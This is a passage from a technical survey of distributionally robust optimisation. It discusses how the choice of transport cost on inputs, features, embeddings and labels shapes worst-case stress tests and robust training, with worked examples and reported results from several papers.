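When the loss is convex, the squared cost lets the tester choose how strongly to alter the data, while the unsquared cost allows only no change or unlimited change. Restricting inputs to a bounded range keeps the surrogate finite but does not produce moderate moves. Along any straight line from $x_0$, a convex loss minus a multiple of the distance is itself convex, so its highest value is at one end. Each point therefore has a best destination either where it started or on the boundary of the range. Losses that are not convex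 can produce moderate moves even with the unsquared cost. The three people in the earlier example moved one or two years because their loss jumped from 0 to 1 and then stopped rising.

Unsquared costs remain common in training. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses an unsquared norm plus a charge for changing the label. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025), which works with unbounded inputs, requires the penalty to be at least the largest dual norm of the loss's slopes, the same threshold as $L$ above. These methods use the worst case to derive a training objective. For the convex loss above, the worst-case loss within radius $\rho$ is the ordinary average plus $L\rho$. The added term depends on the model but not on where the data lie, so it is convenient for optimisation but doesn't help identify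 problematic inputs.

For generating data, a squared cost is usually the better choice. It is almost zero for very short moves, so every point where the loss has a nonzero slope moves at least a little. That can be a disadvantage if the tester wants most records to stay unchanged.

Sinha and colleagues' guarantee that ascent finds the best point requires a cost that curves upwards in all directions. The squared Euclidean norm meets this condition, but the squared maximum norm is flat in some directions. Plain gradient steps are also slow with the maximum norm, because the penalty acts only on the coordinates that have moved furthest. Sinha and colleagues therefore follow each gradient step with a correction that caps every coordinate's displacement at a common limit.

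One experiment on the MNIST handwritten digits compared training under a Euclidean cost with ordinary adversarial training under the maximum norm. With small training budgets, the two performed similarly. With large budgets, the Euclidean version resisted imperceptible attacks better under both norms but did worse against large attacks, especially those measured by the maximum norm. Training against one cost gave some protection against attacks measured by another, but less as the attacks grew larger.

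### Distances between a network's features

No norm on pixels treats a red digit and a grey one as close, although both show the same digit. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, measure distance inside the network instead:

$$c(x, x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\|g(x) - g(x')\|^2,$$

where $g(x)$ is the vector of features that the last hidden layer computes from the image. They call this vector space "semantic" on the strength of earlier findings that distances between the features of large vision models tend to match differences in meaning. In their tests on digits, models trained with this cost transferred better to other digit collections than models trained with a pixel cost. That supports the cost as a training aid, but it does not establish that the altered images keep their meaning.

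There are several reasons to doubt that they must. The final layer computes its predictions from $g(x)$ alone, so the loss also depends on the image only through its features. Two images with the same features have the same loss and a distance of zero, whatever they look like. The opponent's problem is therefore a search over feature vectors. Volpi and colleagues show that, for large $\gamma$ and a network that can produce any feature vector, the best one is roughly

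$$g(x_0) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\nabla_g \ell,$$

a short step in the direction that raises the loss. Many images may produce that vector, and the cost does not favour the ones that still show the original object.

Suppose a classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds only by detecting water in the background, so its features encode the background but not the bird. A transport cost measured on those features is zero for replacing a gull with a sparrow and high for replacing the sea with a field. The cost penalizes changes to whatever the model relies on, including a misleading shortcut, so a stress test based on it puts a high cost on the most revealing change, which here is the change of background.

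The scale of the features is also arbitrary. If we multiply all of them by 10 and divide the final layer's weights by 10, every prediction stays the same but every cost becomes 100 times higher. The same $\gamma$ or $\rho$ can therefore permit different changes to an input in two models that make identical predictions. Its effect can also change during training, because Volpi and colleagues alternate between altering images and training the network on them, and each round of training may change the cost of turning one fixed image into another.

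For a linear network $g(x) = Ax$, this cost is strongly convex only if $A$ sends different inputs to different features, although they state that it is strongly convex for any linear network. The curvature of the cost is $A^\top A$, which is zero in every direction that $A$ maps to zero, and such directions exist whenever there are fewer features than pixels.

Taking $g$ from a separate, fixed network would let us measure the cost in the same way for every model. But a continuous map into fewer dimensions always gives some different inputs the same features, and the tested model may now respond to differences that $g$ misses. The opponent can then raise the loss at zero cost, whatever the penalty weight. Adding a small pixel cost to the feature cost removes these zero-cost changes, but it adds another weight to choose.

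*Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (Qiao, Zhao and Peng, 2020) makes the opposite criticism, that the feature cost keeps altered images too close to the originals. This can be true even when free directions exist, because gradient ascent starts at the original image and follows the loss, which doesn't push it in directions that the features ignore. Qiao and colleagues therefore reward movement in pixel space. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on the original data, and add its reconstruction error to the opponent's objective. The error is large for images unlike the originals, so ascent tends to produce images that look unfamiliar but have similar features. If the features are poor, these are the images most likely to have lost their meaning.

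*AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) instead limits the opponent to adjusting the settings of standard image transformations, such as hue, brightness and translation, applied alone or in sequence. This amounts to an infinite cost on every image that the transformations cannot produce. The objective still includes a feature cost, which stops extreme settings from erasing the image's content. On three benchmarks for transfer to unseen kinds of images, the method had the best average accuracy of those compared. The images keep their meaning mostly because people chose transformations that preserve it, so the method cannot reveal weaknesses to changes outside the chosen list.

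### Learning which features to protect

For the bird classifier, a better cost would be low for changes to the background and high for changes to the bird. Liu, Shen and colleagues use the same example in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, where they try to learn such a cost from data. They start from several training environments, which are datasets collected under different conditions. They assume that some covariates are stable, meaning that they predict the label in the same way in every environment, and that the others add no information about the label once the stable ones are known. Their cost is the weighted squared distance given earlier, with the smallest weight equal to 1.

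The algorithm alternates between the model and the weights:

1. With the weights fixed, gradient ascent moves the training inputs to raise loss minus cost, and gradient descent then fits the model to the moved inputs.
2. With the model's parameters at their current values, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

$$R = \text{average loss over environments} + \alpha \times \text{largest gap in loss between two environments}.$$

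The weights affect $R$ only indirectly, because they change the moved inputs, which change the fitted model, which changes the losses. Liu and colleagues approximate the gradient by multiplying the effects along this chain, using quantities stored during training. After each update they project the weights back into the allowed range.

Raising weights above 1 never lowers the transport cost of a move, so the weighted ambiguity set lies inside the unweighted set of the same radius. Liu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the weighted set is strictly smaller but still allows shifts of the full radius in the features with weight 1. Lowering the radius would also shrink the set, but it would restrict shifts in all features.

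In a small regression problem, the label depends on a stable covariate $S$, while a second covariate $V$ is a noisy multiple of the label, and the multiple differs between environments. As the radius grows, ordinary Wasserstein DRO shrinks the coefficients of both covariates and predicts poorly. The weighted version mainly shrinks the coefficient of $V$, as expected from the formula for the regularisation term.

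A larger simulation of the same kind had five stable and five unstable covariates. The training data came from the first three environments, and the link between the unstable covariates and the label was weaker in the other seven. The table gives average prediction errors over 15 runs. Invariant risk minimisation is a rival method for finding a predictor that works in every training environment.

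| Method | Environment 1 (training) | Environment 3 (training) | Environment 4 (test) | Environment 10 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.281 | 0.341 | 0.461 | 0.824 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.286 | 0.334 | 0.435 | 0.744 |
| Wasserstein DRO, equal weights | 0.282 | 0.399 | 0.599 | 1.165 |
| Stable Adversarial Learning | 0.324 | 0.331 | 0.358 | 0.458 |

DRO with equal weights did worse than ordinary training in the test environments, so DRO with a badly chosen cost can be worse than no DRO. The learned weights removed most of the deterioration, but the error in environment 1 was higher.

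The method made a similar trade-off on real data. Liu and colleagues trained it on prices of houses in King County, in the United States, that were built in the first two decades of the twentieth century. It did worse than both robust alternatives on houses from the two earliest periods and better on later ones. On a version of MNIST in which colour misleadingly predicts the label, it reached 57% accuracy, against 48% for equal weights and 8.5% for ordinary training. This is still weak, since guessing gives 50% on a two-class task.

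The simulations match the method's assumptions because their stable covariates really are stable. In practice, the training environments must differ from one another in the same ways that future data will differ from them. If a feature's relationship with the label held in all of them and later breaks, the algorithm may have given that feature a high weight and so ruled out the shift that occurs. The algorithm also chooses weights to produce a model with low and even losses, not to stress-test one. A tester who reuses them will barely test the features that the model was trained to rely on.

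### Text

The duality theorem covers both text and images, but searching for worst-case data is harder with text. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is no token a tenth of the way from "good" to "fine". Gradient ascent needs such intermediate points, and trying every combination of replacements is infeasible for all but the shortest texts.

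Most methods therefore move the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens in the model. The cost is then a squared distance between vectors, as for any other continuous input. But the worst-case vectors usually don't correspond to any actual text. Rounding each one to the nearest token may restore the original sentence or produce a word with a different meaning, since words that occur in similar contexts, even opposites, can have similar embeddings.

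*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies such a cost to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to a prompt, one marked as better. The cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|h - h'\|^2$ for changing the prompt's embedding from $h'$ to $h$, and infinite for changing either answer. Gradient ascent moves each prompt's embedding under a fixed penalty weight, with a cap on the distance. One version of the method uses only these prompt changes. Jian and Yang tested it on the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B and measured how often the model preferred the better answer, on average and in the worst of six groups of similar examples.

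| Test data | Average, DPO | Average, moved prompts | Worst group, DPO | Worst group, moved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.9% | 85.9% | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Synonyms in prompts | 83.2% | 84.7% | 77.0% | 81.1% |
| Changed preferences | 82.9% | 85.0% | 78.2% | 83.0% |

Training on moved embeddings helped when the test prompts contained synonyms. However, it helped slightly more when the preferences changed, which moving prompts does not represent. The worst group improved most with no shift. These gains look more like a general regularising effect than evidence that distances between embeddings match changes of wording. On a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy with synonyms rose by only 0.9 points, about the size of the variation between runs, and the worst group did not improve. Increasing the prompt radius from very small values raised accuracy at first but soon stopped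 helping. Jian and Yang acknowledge that moved embeddings only approximate changes to tokens, and suggest searching over token substitutions or paraphrases directly.

Other recent work changes quantities that are even further removed from the text. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) shifts the average embedding of each sentence in a collection of film reviews by a set distance. It treats the result as a practical proxy, because shifting an average does not control the whole distribution of embeddings. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) transports only a single number per comparison, the gap in score between the preferred and the rejected answer. The cost of changing that number is easy to define, and the number is easy to search over, but the resulting worst case contains no new text for a tester to read.

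## Choosing the cost of changing a label

Labels can change as well as inputs. Annotators make mistakes, and people with the same demographics may be employed at different rates in two states. To include such changes in a stress test, the tester adds a charge for the label to the cost on inputs. In classification the usual form is

$$c\big((x, y), (x', y')\big) = c_x(x, x') + \kappa\,\mathbf{1}[y \ne y'],$$

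where $c_x$ is a cost on inputs and $\mathbf{1}[y \ne y']$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. In regression the label is a number, so the second term becomes $\kappa|y - y'|$ and larger changes cost more. Ibrahim, Rozas and Gebraeel (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine*, interpret the label cost $\kappa$ as the distance between two samples with identical features and different labels. A penalty weight $\gamma$ on the whole cost gives inputs the weight $\gamma_x = \gamma$ and labels the weight $\gamma_y = \gamma\kappa$.

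In the three-person example, suppose there are two classes and flipping a label costs $\kappa = 1.5$. The people at 1 and 4 can each reach an error at a cost of 1, so the opponent moves them. Moving the person at 0 would take two years and cost 2, so the opponent flips that person's label instead. The budget needed for an error rate of 1 falls from 4/3 to 7/6. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the opponent flips all three labels and moves nobody. A low label cost can therefore hide weaknesses that input changes would reveal, such as the weak region between 2 and 3 in this example.

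### Infinite, finite and zero label costs

An infinite $\kappa$ keeps the labels fixed, just as an infinite weight keeps a feature fixed, so every distribution in the ambiguity set has the same mix of labels as the nominal one. Standard adversarial training makes the same assumption because it considers uncertainty only in the covariates (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, 2025). Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues find the assumption counterintuitive in regression. If a sample contains houses sold for \$200,000 and \$210,000 but none in between, no distribution in the set contains a house sold for \$205,000. $P(y \mid x)$ can still change, because each point keeps its label when its features change.

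With a finite $\kappa$, a budget of $\rho$ can flip at most a share $\rho/\kappa$ of the labels. A tester who wants to allow for 5% of labels being wrong should therefore set $\kappa$ to at most $20\rho$.

Liu and colleagues make a similar calculation for labels of −1 and 1. With the cost $|y - y'|$, flipping a label costs 2, so if annotators mislabel a share $\xi$ of the data, the observed distribution lies within $2\xi$ of the correct one. They prove that a robust neural network trained on such data approaches the lowest possible error rate on correctly labelled data as the sample grows, provided the radius shrinks fast enough. But the radius must be at least $2\xi$, so the guarantee applies only if the share of wrong labels shrinks too, rather than staying constant.

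In the simulations, models were trained on 1,000 samples with up to a quarter of the labels reversed, then tested on correctly labelled data. With no labels reversed, robust training reached 86.8% accuracy and ordinary training reached 77.2%. With a quarter reversed, the figures were 83.0% and 81.3%. The advantage was largest when every label was correct, so most of it probably came from general regularisation rather than protection against wrong labels.

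If $\kappa = 0$, flipping a label adds nothing to the transport cost, so the worst-case error rate of every two-class classifier is 100%, even at radius zero. Robust training can also fail when $\kappa$ is positive. If $\kappa \le 2\rho$, the opponent can flip the label on half the weight of every data point, so that each input has both labels equally often. The worst-case logistic loss of any model is then at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A model that always gives each class a probability of 50% has exactly this loss whatever the opponent does, so it is optimal even though it ignores its inputs.

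### One search for each candidate label

Gradient ascent can change an image gradually, but there is nothing between the labels "3" and "8" for it to pass through. The separable cost avoids this difficulty because it lets us write the robust surrogate as

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; x_0, y_0) = \max_{y} \Big\{ \sup_{x} \big[ \ell(\theta; x, y) - \gamma_x\, c_x(x, x_0) \big] - \gamma_y\, \mathbf{1}[y \ne y_0] \Big\}.$$

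For each data point, the tester can therefore proceed as follows:

1. Set the label to each class in turn, and search for the input with the highest loss minus input charge.
2. Subtract $\gamma_y$ from the result for every class except the recorded one.
3. Keep the label and input with the highest remaining value.

*Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* uses the same structure in a training problem. For each data point, its program has one constraint for the recorded label and one for every alternative, with the cost of changing the label subtracted. Each data point therefore needs one search per class, or 1,000 searches in a problem with 1,000 classes.

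With several classes, using the same cost for every wrong label tends to produce implausible flips. Suppose a model gives an image of a 3 a probability of 0.9 of being a 3, 0.0999 of being an 8 and 0.0001 of being a 1, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the label. Relabelling the image as an 8 raises the loss by $\log(0.9/0.0999) \approx 2.2$, and relabelling it as a 1 raises it by $\log(0.9/0.0001) \approx 9.1$. If the cost is low enough for the opponent to change the label, it chooses the 1, although a person is more likely to confuse a 3 with an 8.

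The tester can instead set a different penalty for each pair of labels, and the three steps stay the same. If changing a 3 to an 8 has a penalty of 2 and changing it to a 1 has a penalty of 10, only the change to 8 increases the loss by more than its penalty. The penalties could follow the groups used in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who simulated realistic label shifts in the MNIST digits by replacing labels only within groups of similar digits, such as 3, 5 and 8, or 1, 2 and 7. Low penalties within these groups and high ones between them would lead the opponent to favour the same kinds of label changes.

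### Which labels flip first

When the loss counts errors, flipping the label of any correctly classified point raises the loss by 1. A budget used only for flips therefore raises the error rate of any two-class classifier by $\rho/\kappa$, until the rate reaches 100%. The model affects the resulting error rate only through its original accuracy.

Logistic loss distinguishes between points. For labels $y = \pm 1$, let $m = y\, w \cdot x$ be the margin, which is positive if the model is right and grows with its confidence. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and a flip changes the sign of the margin. With $x$ held fixed, the loss rises by

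$$\log(1 + e^{m}) - \log(1 + e^{-m}) = m,$$

because $1 + e^m = e^m(1 + e^{-m})$. A flip therefore pays exactly when the margin exceeds $\gamma_y$.

| Margin | Probability of recorded label | Loss | Loss after a flip | Flip at $\gamma_y = 1$? | Flip at $\gamma_y = 3$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.31 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 | No | No |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | Yes | No |
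| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 | Yes | Yes |

As $\gamma_y$ falls, the first labels to flip are those of the points that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence. Misclassified points never flip, since a flip would turn their errors into correct answers. Annotators are more likely to mislabel ambiguous cases, which tend to have small margins, so the flips don't imitate ordinary annotation noise well. They better represent a conditional shift that breaks the relationship between inputs and labels where the model relies on it most.

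If the input can move too, the search with the recorded label raises a linear classifier's loss by moving the point towards and past the decision boundary. The search with the flipped label raises the loss by moving the point the opposite way, deeper into its original class, so the worst-case point is a clearer example of that class with the wrong label.

### Robust logistic regression

For logistic regression, training against both kinds of change is a convex problem when the cost on inputs is an unsquared norm and inputs can be any vector. As shown earlier, the surrogate for a convex loss is then finite only if $\gamma$ is at least the Lipschitz constant, here $\|w\|_*$, and the best input is the original one. Each search over inputs therefore reduces to a condition on $\gamma$, and only the choice of label remains. Substituting this into the duality theorem gives the program of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh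 and colleagues:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{w, \gamma, s} \quad & \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \log(1 + e^{-y_i w \cdot x_i}) \le s_i, \\
& \log(1 + e^{y_i w \cdot x_i}) - \kappa\gamma \le s_i, \\
& \|w\|_* \le \gamma,
\end{aligned}$$

with the first two constraints for every $i$. They make $s_i$ at least the loss under the recorded label and at least the loss under the flipped label minus its charge. Since a flip raises the loss by the margin $m_i$, we can eliminate $s_i$ and write the objective as

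$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log(1 + e^{-m_i}) + \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (m_i - \kappa\gamma)_+.$$

The last term vanishes as $\kappa$ grows. The smallest allowed $\gamma$ is then the best one, so $\gamma = \|w\|_*$ and training minimises the ordinary average loss plus $\rho\|w\|_*$, which is logistic regression with norm regularisation. A finite $\kappa$ is enough for this. No margin can exceed $\|w\|_*\|x_i\|$, so the last term is zero once $\kappa$ is at least the largest input norm in the sample.

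Below that value, flips may raise the loss more than input changes do. Take $w = 2$ and three records with label 1 at $x = 0.5$, 1 and 3, so that the margins are 1, 2 and 6. With $\rho = 0.1$, changing inputs can raise the average loss by at most $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. If $\kappa = 2$, the same budget can flip 5% of the total weight. Flipping that much of the record at 3 raises the average loss by $0.05 \times 6 = 0.3$. In general, a flip gains $m_i/\kappa$ per unit of cost and an input change gains at most $\|w\|_*$, so flips are the better use of the budget only for points further than $\kappa$ from the decision boundary. A finite $\kappa$ therefore adds a penalty for extreme confidence to the usual penalty on the coefficients.

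This worst case is less useful for generating inputs, because it changes inputs only by moving a vanishing share of the data off to infinity, as in the earlier example where no worst case exists. The only altered data a tester can inspect are the records with flipped labels.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues tested $\kappa$ values of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and infinity on a related linear classifier, the support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - m)$. They trained it on 500 MNIST images at a time to distinguish 1 from 7, 3 from 8 or 4 from 9, and measured changes to images by the maximum norm. A $\kappa$ of 0.25 gave the highest test accuracy at every radius, and accuracy was significantly lower at smaller and larger values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this $\kappa$ gives flipping a label the same transport cost as changing every pixel by a quarter of the brightness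 range.

They also tested nonlinear versions of the classifier, choosing $\kappa$ and $\rho$ by cross-validation on the training data alone. In distinguishing 3 from 8, a polynomial version improved from 95.2% accuracy with infinite $\kappa$ to 97.0% with a chosen $\kappa$. A version based on Gaussian functions improved only from 97.0% to 97.2%, so choosing the label cost helped little when the model was already better.

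### Worst-case versions of ten digits

To see what the altered data look like, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues fixed the parameters of a support vector machine that distinguishes 3 from 8 and computed the worst case for a nominal sample of ten MNIST images. They used radii of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, with $\kappa$ either zero or infinite, and restricted pixels to valid brightness values.

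The hinge loss has two linear pieces, one flat and one sloping. Their convex program therefore allows each image up to four altered versions, one for each combination of label and piece, and optimizes the changes to each version and its weight. In every case they examined, one version received all of the image's weight. Each setting thus produced ten altered images, which one can view as a worst-case training set.

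The images changed more severely as the radius grew. With infinite $\kappa$, every image kept its label. With zero $\kappa$, labels could flip at no transport cost, and a flip raises the hinge loss of any correctly classified image even when the image cannot change. The pictures illustrate both extremes well but don't help in choosing a value between them.

### Changing a numerical label

In regression, the opponent can change labels by any amount. Consider a linear model whose loss rises by at most $L$ per unit of error, such as absolute error with $L = 1$. With the cost $\|x - x'\| + \kappa|y - y'|$ and no limits on the data, the results of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a worst-case rise in loss of

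$$\rho L \max\{\|w\|_*,\; 1/\kappa\}.$$

One unit of budget can change the error by $\|w\|_*$ through the input or by $1/\kappa$ through the label, and the opponent uses the whole budget on whichever changes the error more. While $\|w\|_*$ is below $1/\kappa$, shrinking the coefficients does not reduce the added term.

Squared error requires squared costs, for labels as well as inputs. If labels cannot change, the worst-case loss of a linear model is

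$$\Big(\sqrt{\text{average squared error}} + \sqrt{\rho}\,\|w\|_*\Big)^2,$$

a known result that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate regularisation.

When labels can change too, squared costs make the opponent combine both kinds of change. Take a model with one covariate that predicts $wx$, and let $r$ be its prediction minus the label at the original point. If the input changes by $\delta_x$ and the label by $\delta_y$, the penalised problem is

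$$\sup_{\delta_x, \delta_y} \Big\{ \tfrac{1}{2}(r + w\delta_x - \delta_y)^2 - \gamma_x\delta_x^2 - \gamma_y\delta_y^2 \Big\}.$$

Let $u = w\delta_x - \delta_y$ be the total change in the error. We first find the cheapest way to produce a given $u$ and then choose the best $u$. Minimising the charge for fixed $u$ gives

$$\delta_x = \frac{w/\gamma_x}{A}\,u, \qquad \delta_y = -\frac{1/\gamma_y}{A}\,u, \qquad A = \frac{w^2}{\gamma_x} + \frac{1}{\gamma_y},$$

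at a charge of $u^2/A$. What remains is to maximise $\tfrac{1}{2}(r + u)^2 - u^2/A$. Its second derivative is $1 - 2/A$, so the expression has a finite maximum for every $r$ only if $A < 2$. Setting the first derivative to zero then gives $u = rA/(2 - A)$, and so

$$\delta_x = \frac{r\,w/\gamma_x}{2 - A}, \qquad \delta_y = -\frac{r/\gamma_y}{2 - A}, \qquad \phi_\gamma = \frac{r^2}{2 - A}.$$

Suppose $w = 2$ and the original point has $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The model predicts 2, so $r = 1$ and the loss is 0.5. If $\gamma_x = 4$ and $\gamma_y = 2$, then $\kappa = 0.5$ and $A = 1.5$. The input rises to 2 and the label falls to 0. The prediction is now 4, so the loss is 8, and the penalty is $4 + 2 = 6$. The table compares this with the results when $\gamma_x$, $\gamma_y$ or both are infinite.

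| What can change | $\delta_x$ | $\delta_y$ | Loss | Charge | Loss minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Label only | 0 | −0.33 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Input only | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | −1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Allowing both changes raises the loss minus the charge by 1.5, more than twice the sum of the gains from allowing each change alone (0.17 and 0.5). Squared error grows faster as the error gets larger, so changing either the label or the input increases the gain from changing the other.

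For the same reason, a tester cannot check the two weights separately. In this example, the surrogate is finite for input changes alone if $\gamma_x > 2$ and for label changes alone if $\gamma_y > 0.5$. With $\gamma_x = 4$ and $\gamma_y = 1$, each weight is twice its threshold, but together they give $A = 2$, and the opponent can raise the loss minus the charge without limit.

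## Bounding input shift and conditional shift separately

An infinite label cost allows some conditional shifts and excludes some covariate shifts, although researchers often treat it as restricting the opponent to covariate shift. Sinha and colleagues name this cost after covariate shift, and *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses a Wasserstein ball on inputs for a setting where "there is only a shift in the covariates".

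### What an infinite label cost fixes

Let $x$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let $y = x$, and let the transport cost of changing $x$ be 1. Suppose the opponent moves 0.2 of the probability mass from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$. This changes no labels, but it lowers $P(y = 1 \mid x = 1)$ from 1 to $0.5/0.7$.

Suppose instead that $y = x$ still holds and $P(x = 1)$ rises to 0.7. This is pure covariate shift, but it raises the share of label 1 from 0.5 to 0.7, so any transport plan must change some labels.

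| | Nominal | Inputs moved, labels kept | Pure covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(x = 1)$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $P(y = 1 \mid x = 1)$ | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| $P(y = 1)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Distance from nominal, infinite $\kappa$ | 0 | 0.2 | Infinite |
| Error rate of the classifier that predicts $y = x$ | 0% | 20% | 0% |

No covariate shift can make this classifier wrong, but a stress test with infinite $\kappa$ and a radius of 0.2 gives an error rate of 20%. A tester who attributed these errors to covariate shift might collect more data at $x = 1$ or reweight the sample, neither of which would help.

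What the infinite cost does fix is the label of each moved point, and hence the share of each label. The distance then splits by class:

$$W_c(P, P_0) = \sum_y P_0(y)\, W_{c_x}\big(P(x \mid y),\, P_0(x \mid y)\big) \quad \text{if } P(y) = P_0(y) \text{ for every } y,$$

and it is infinite otherwise. The opponent can therefore change only the distribution of inputs within each class.

Keeping the label is harmless if the move doesn't change the correct label, as with an imperceptible change to a photograph. To produce pure covariate shift with larger moves, the tester would have to relabel each moved point by drawing from $P(y \mid x)$ at its destination, which requires knowing $P(y \mid x)$ there. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) studies an opponent who produces this kind of shift, moving inputs by gradient ascent on an objective that depends only on the input distribution.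 This objective makes sense only if a fixed rule determines the labels at every input.

### Transport within each class

Moving inputs within a class is a natural model when the label comes before the input. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, point out that the label comes first when people photograph a requested object, but not when an annotator labels an existing photograph. They divide an image's hidden features into core features, whose distribution within a class stays stable, and style features such as brightness, position and image quality, which may shift.

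In one example, a network learns to detect glasses from portraits in which the images of people with glasses are lower quality. Its error rate is 2% on similar test images but 65% when the images of people without glasses are lower quality instead. The error can rise this much even if the share of people with glasses stays the same.

The distance measures transport of the style features only, among images with the same class and, where known, the same person or object. The cost is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to the features' usual variation. Since the style features are not directly observed, the method penalises the model when its predictions or losses vary between images of the same person or object, rather than moving the features themselves. This requires a class label for every image and an identity for a small fraction of them. The method does not require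 $P(y \mid x)$ to be smooth in $x$, but assumes that class and identity fully determine the core features.

Label shares stay fixed in this approach too. A tester who expects them to change can reweight the classes before moving any inputs. In the two-point example, raising the weight of class 1 to 0.7 gives exactly the covariate shift that transport could not produce.

### Matching inputs before comparing labels

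Another option is to restrict the transport plan. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, use causal transport, in which the new input may depend on the original input but not on the original label. If $(X_0, Y_0)$ is the original point and $(X, Y)$ its destination, the condition is that $X$ is independent of $Y_0$ given $X_0$. They also add an entropy term that makes the worst-case distribution continuous. Without it, the penalised problem is

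$$E_{X_0}\Big[\sup_x \Big\{ E_{Y_0 \mid X_0}\Big[\sup_y \big\{\ell(\theta; x, y) - \gamma_y\, c_y(y, Y_0)\big\}\Big] - \gamma_x\, c_x(x, X_0)\Big\}\Big].$$

The choice of $x$ now comes before the average over labels, so if an input occurs with both labels, the opponent can no longer move only the points whose labels would become errors.

The condition does not rule out the counterexample. The input determines the label there, so a move that depends on the label can be written as a function of the input alone. The same is true of any sample in which no input occurs twice, which is typical with continuous covariates.

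*Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024) compares causal plans with bi-causal ones, which satisfy the condition in both directions. For a single input and label, the bi-causal distance is

$$\inf_{M}\; E_M\Big[c_x(X, X_0) + \kappa\, W\big(P(y \mid X),\, P_0(y \mid X_0)\big)\Big],$$

where $M$ couples only the two input distributions and $W$ is the distance between label distributions when changing a label costs 1. The move from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ now costs about $0.2 + 0.29\kappa$ instead of 0.2, so an infinite $\kappa$ excludes it. However, the pure covariate shift costs $0.2 + 0.2\kappa$, so an infinite $\kappa$ still excludes that too.

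The measures that Chen and Xia proposed in 2026 report the two parts of this sum separately, using the pairing of inputs described earlier:

$$S_{\text{cov}} = \inf_M E_M[d_x(X, X_0)], \qquad S_{\text{cpt}} = E_{M^*}\Big[W_1\big(P(y \mid X),\, P_0(y \mid X_0)\big)\Big],$$

where $M^*$ is the best plan in the first problem and their entropy term is left out. They prove that

$$E_P[\ell] \le E_{P_0}[\ell] + L_x S_{\text{cov}} + L_y S_{\text{cpt}},$$

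where $L_x$ limits how fast the loss can change as the model's input changes, and $L_y$ does the same for the label. A tester who sets one limit for each measure therefore gets an upper bound on the loss with separate budgets for the two kinds of shift.

In the two-point example, moving inputs with their labels gives $S_{\text{cov}} = 0.2$ and $S_{\text{cpt}} \approx 0.29$, while the pure covariate shift gives 0.2 for both. $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is nonzero in the second case because the transport plan must match some of the new weight at $x = 1$ with old weight at $x = 0$, where the labels differ. $S_{\text{cpt}}$ therefore also measures how $P(y \mid x)$ varies between inputs, and it is small under covariate shift only if matched inputs have similar label distributions.

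Estimating $S_{\text{cpt}}$ requires labelled samples from both populations. The estimator averages the distance between the two labels in each matched pair. The estimate is too high when labels are random, because two draws from the same label distribution can differ, but this bias disappears if inputs determine labels. The convergence proof assumes that the total variation distance between $P(y \mid x)$ at two inputs is at most a constant times the distance between those inputs. $S_{\text{cov}}$ is difficult to estimate because two samples from the same high-dimensional distribution can lie far apart. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half and using the distance between the halves.

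Chen and Xia tested the bound on data from a competition to predict the transition temperatures of enzymes. The data covered 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. After training on 60 families, they computed a bound for each of the other 120. Most bounds were slightly above the actual error, and the conditional term was large, so they attribute the poor predictions to conditional shift. The two-point example gives reason for caution, because the conditional term could also be large if families have different inputs and therefore different temperatures.

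*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) avoids this mixing by applying the old labelling rule to the new inputs and measuring the distance between the resulting distribution of labels and the actual one. This distance is zero under pure covariate shift, but computing it requires knowing the old rule at the new inputs. The distance can also miss conditional shifts that leave the overall distribution of labels unchanged. If $y = 1 - x$ replaces $y = x$ in the original two-point distribution, every label changes but the distance is zero.

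### Changing only the conditional distribution

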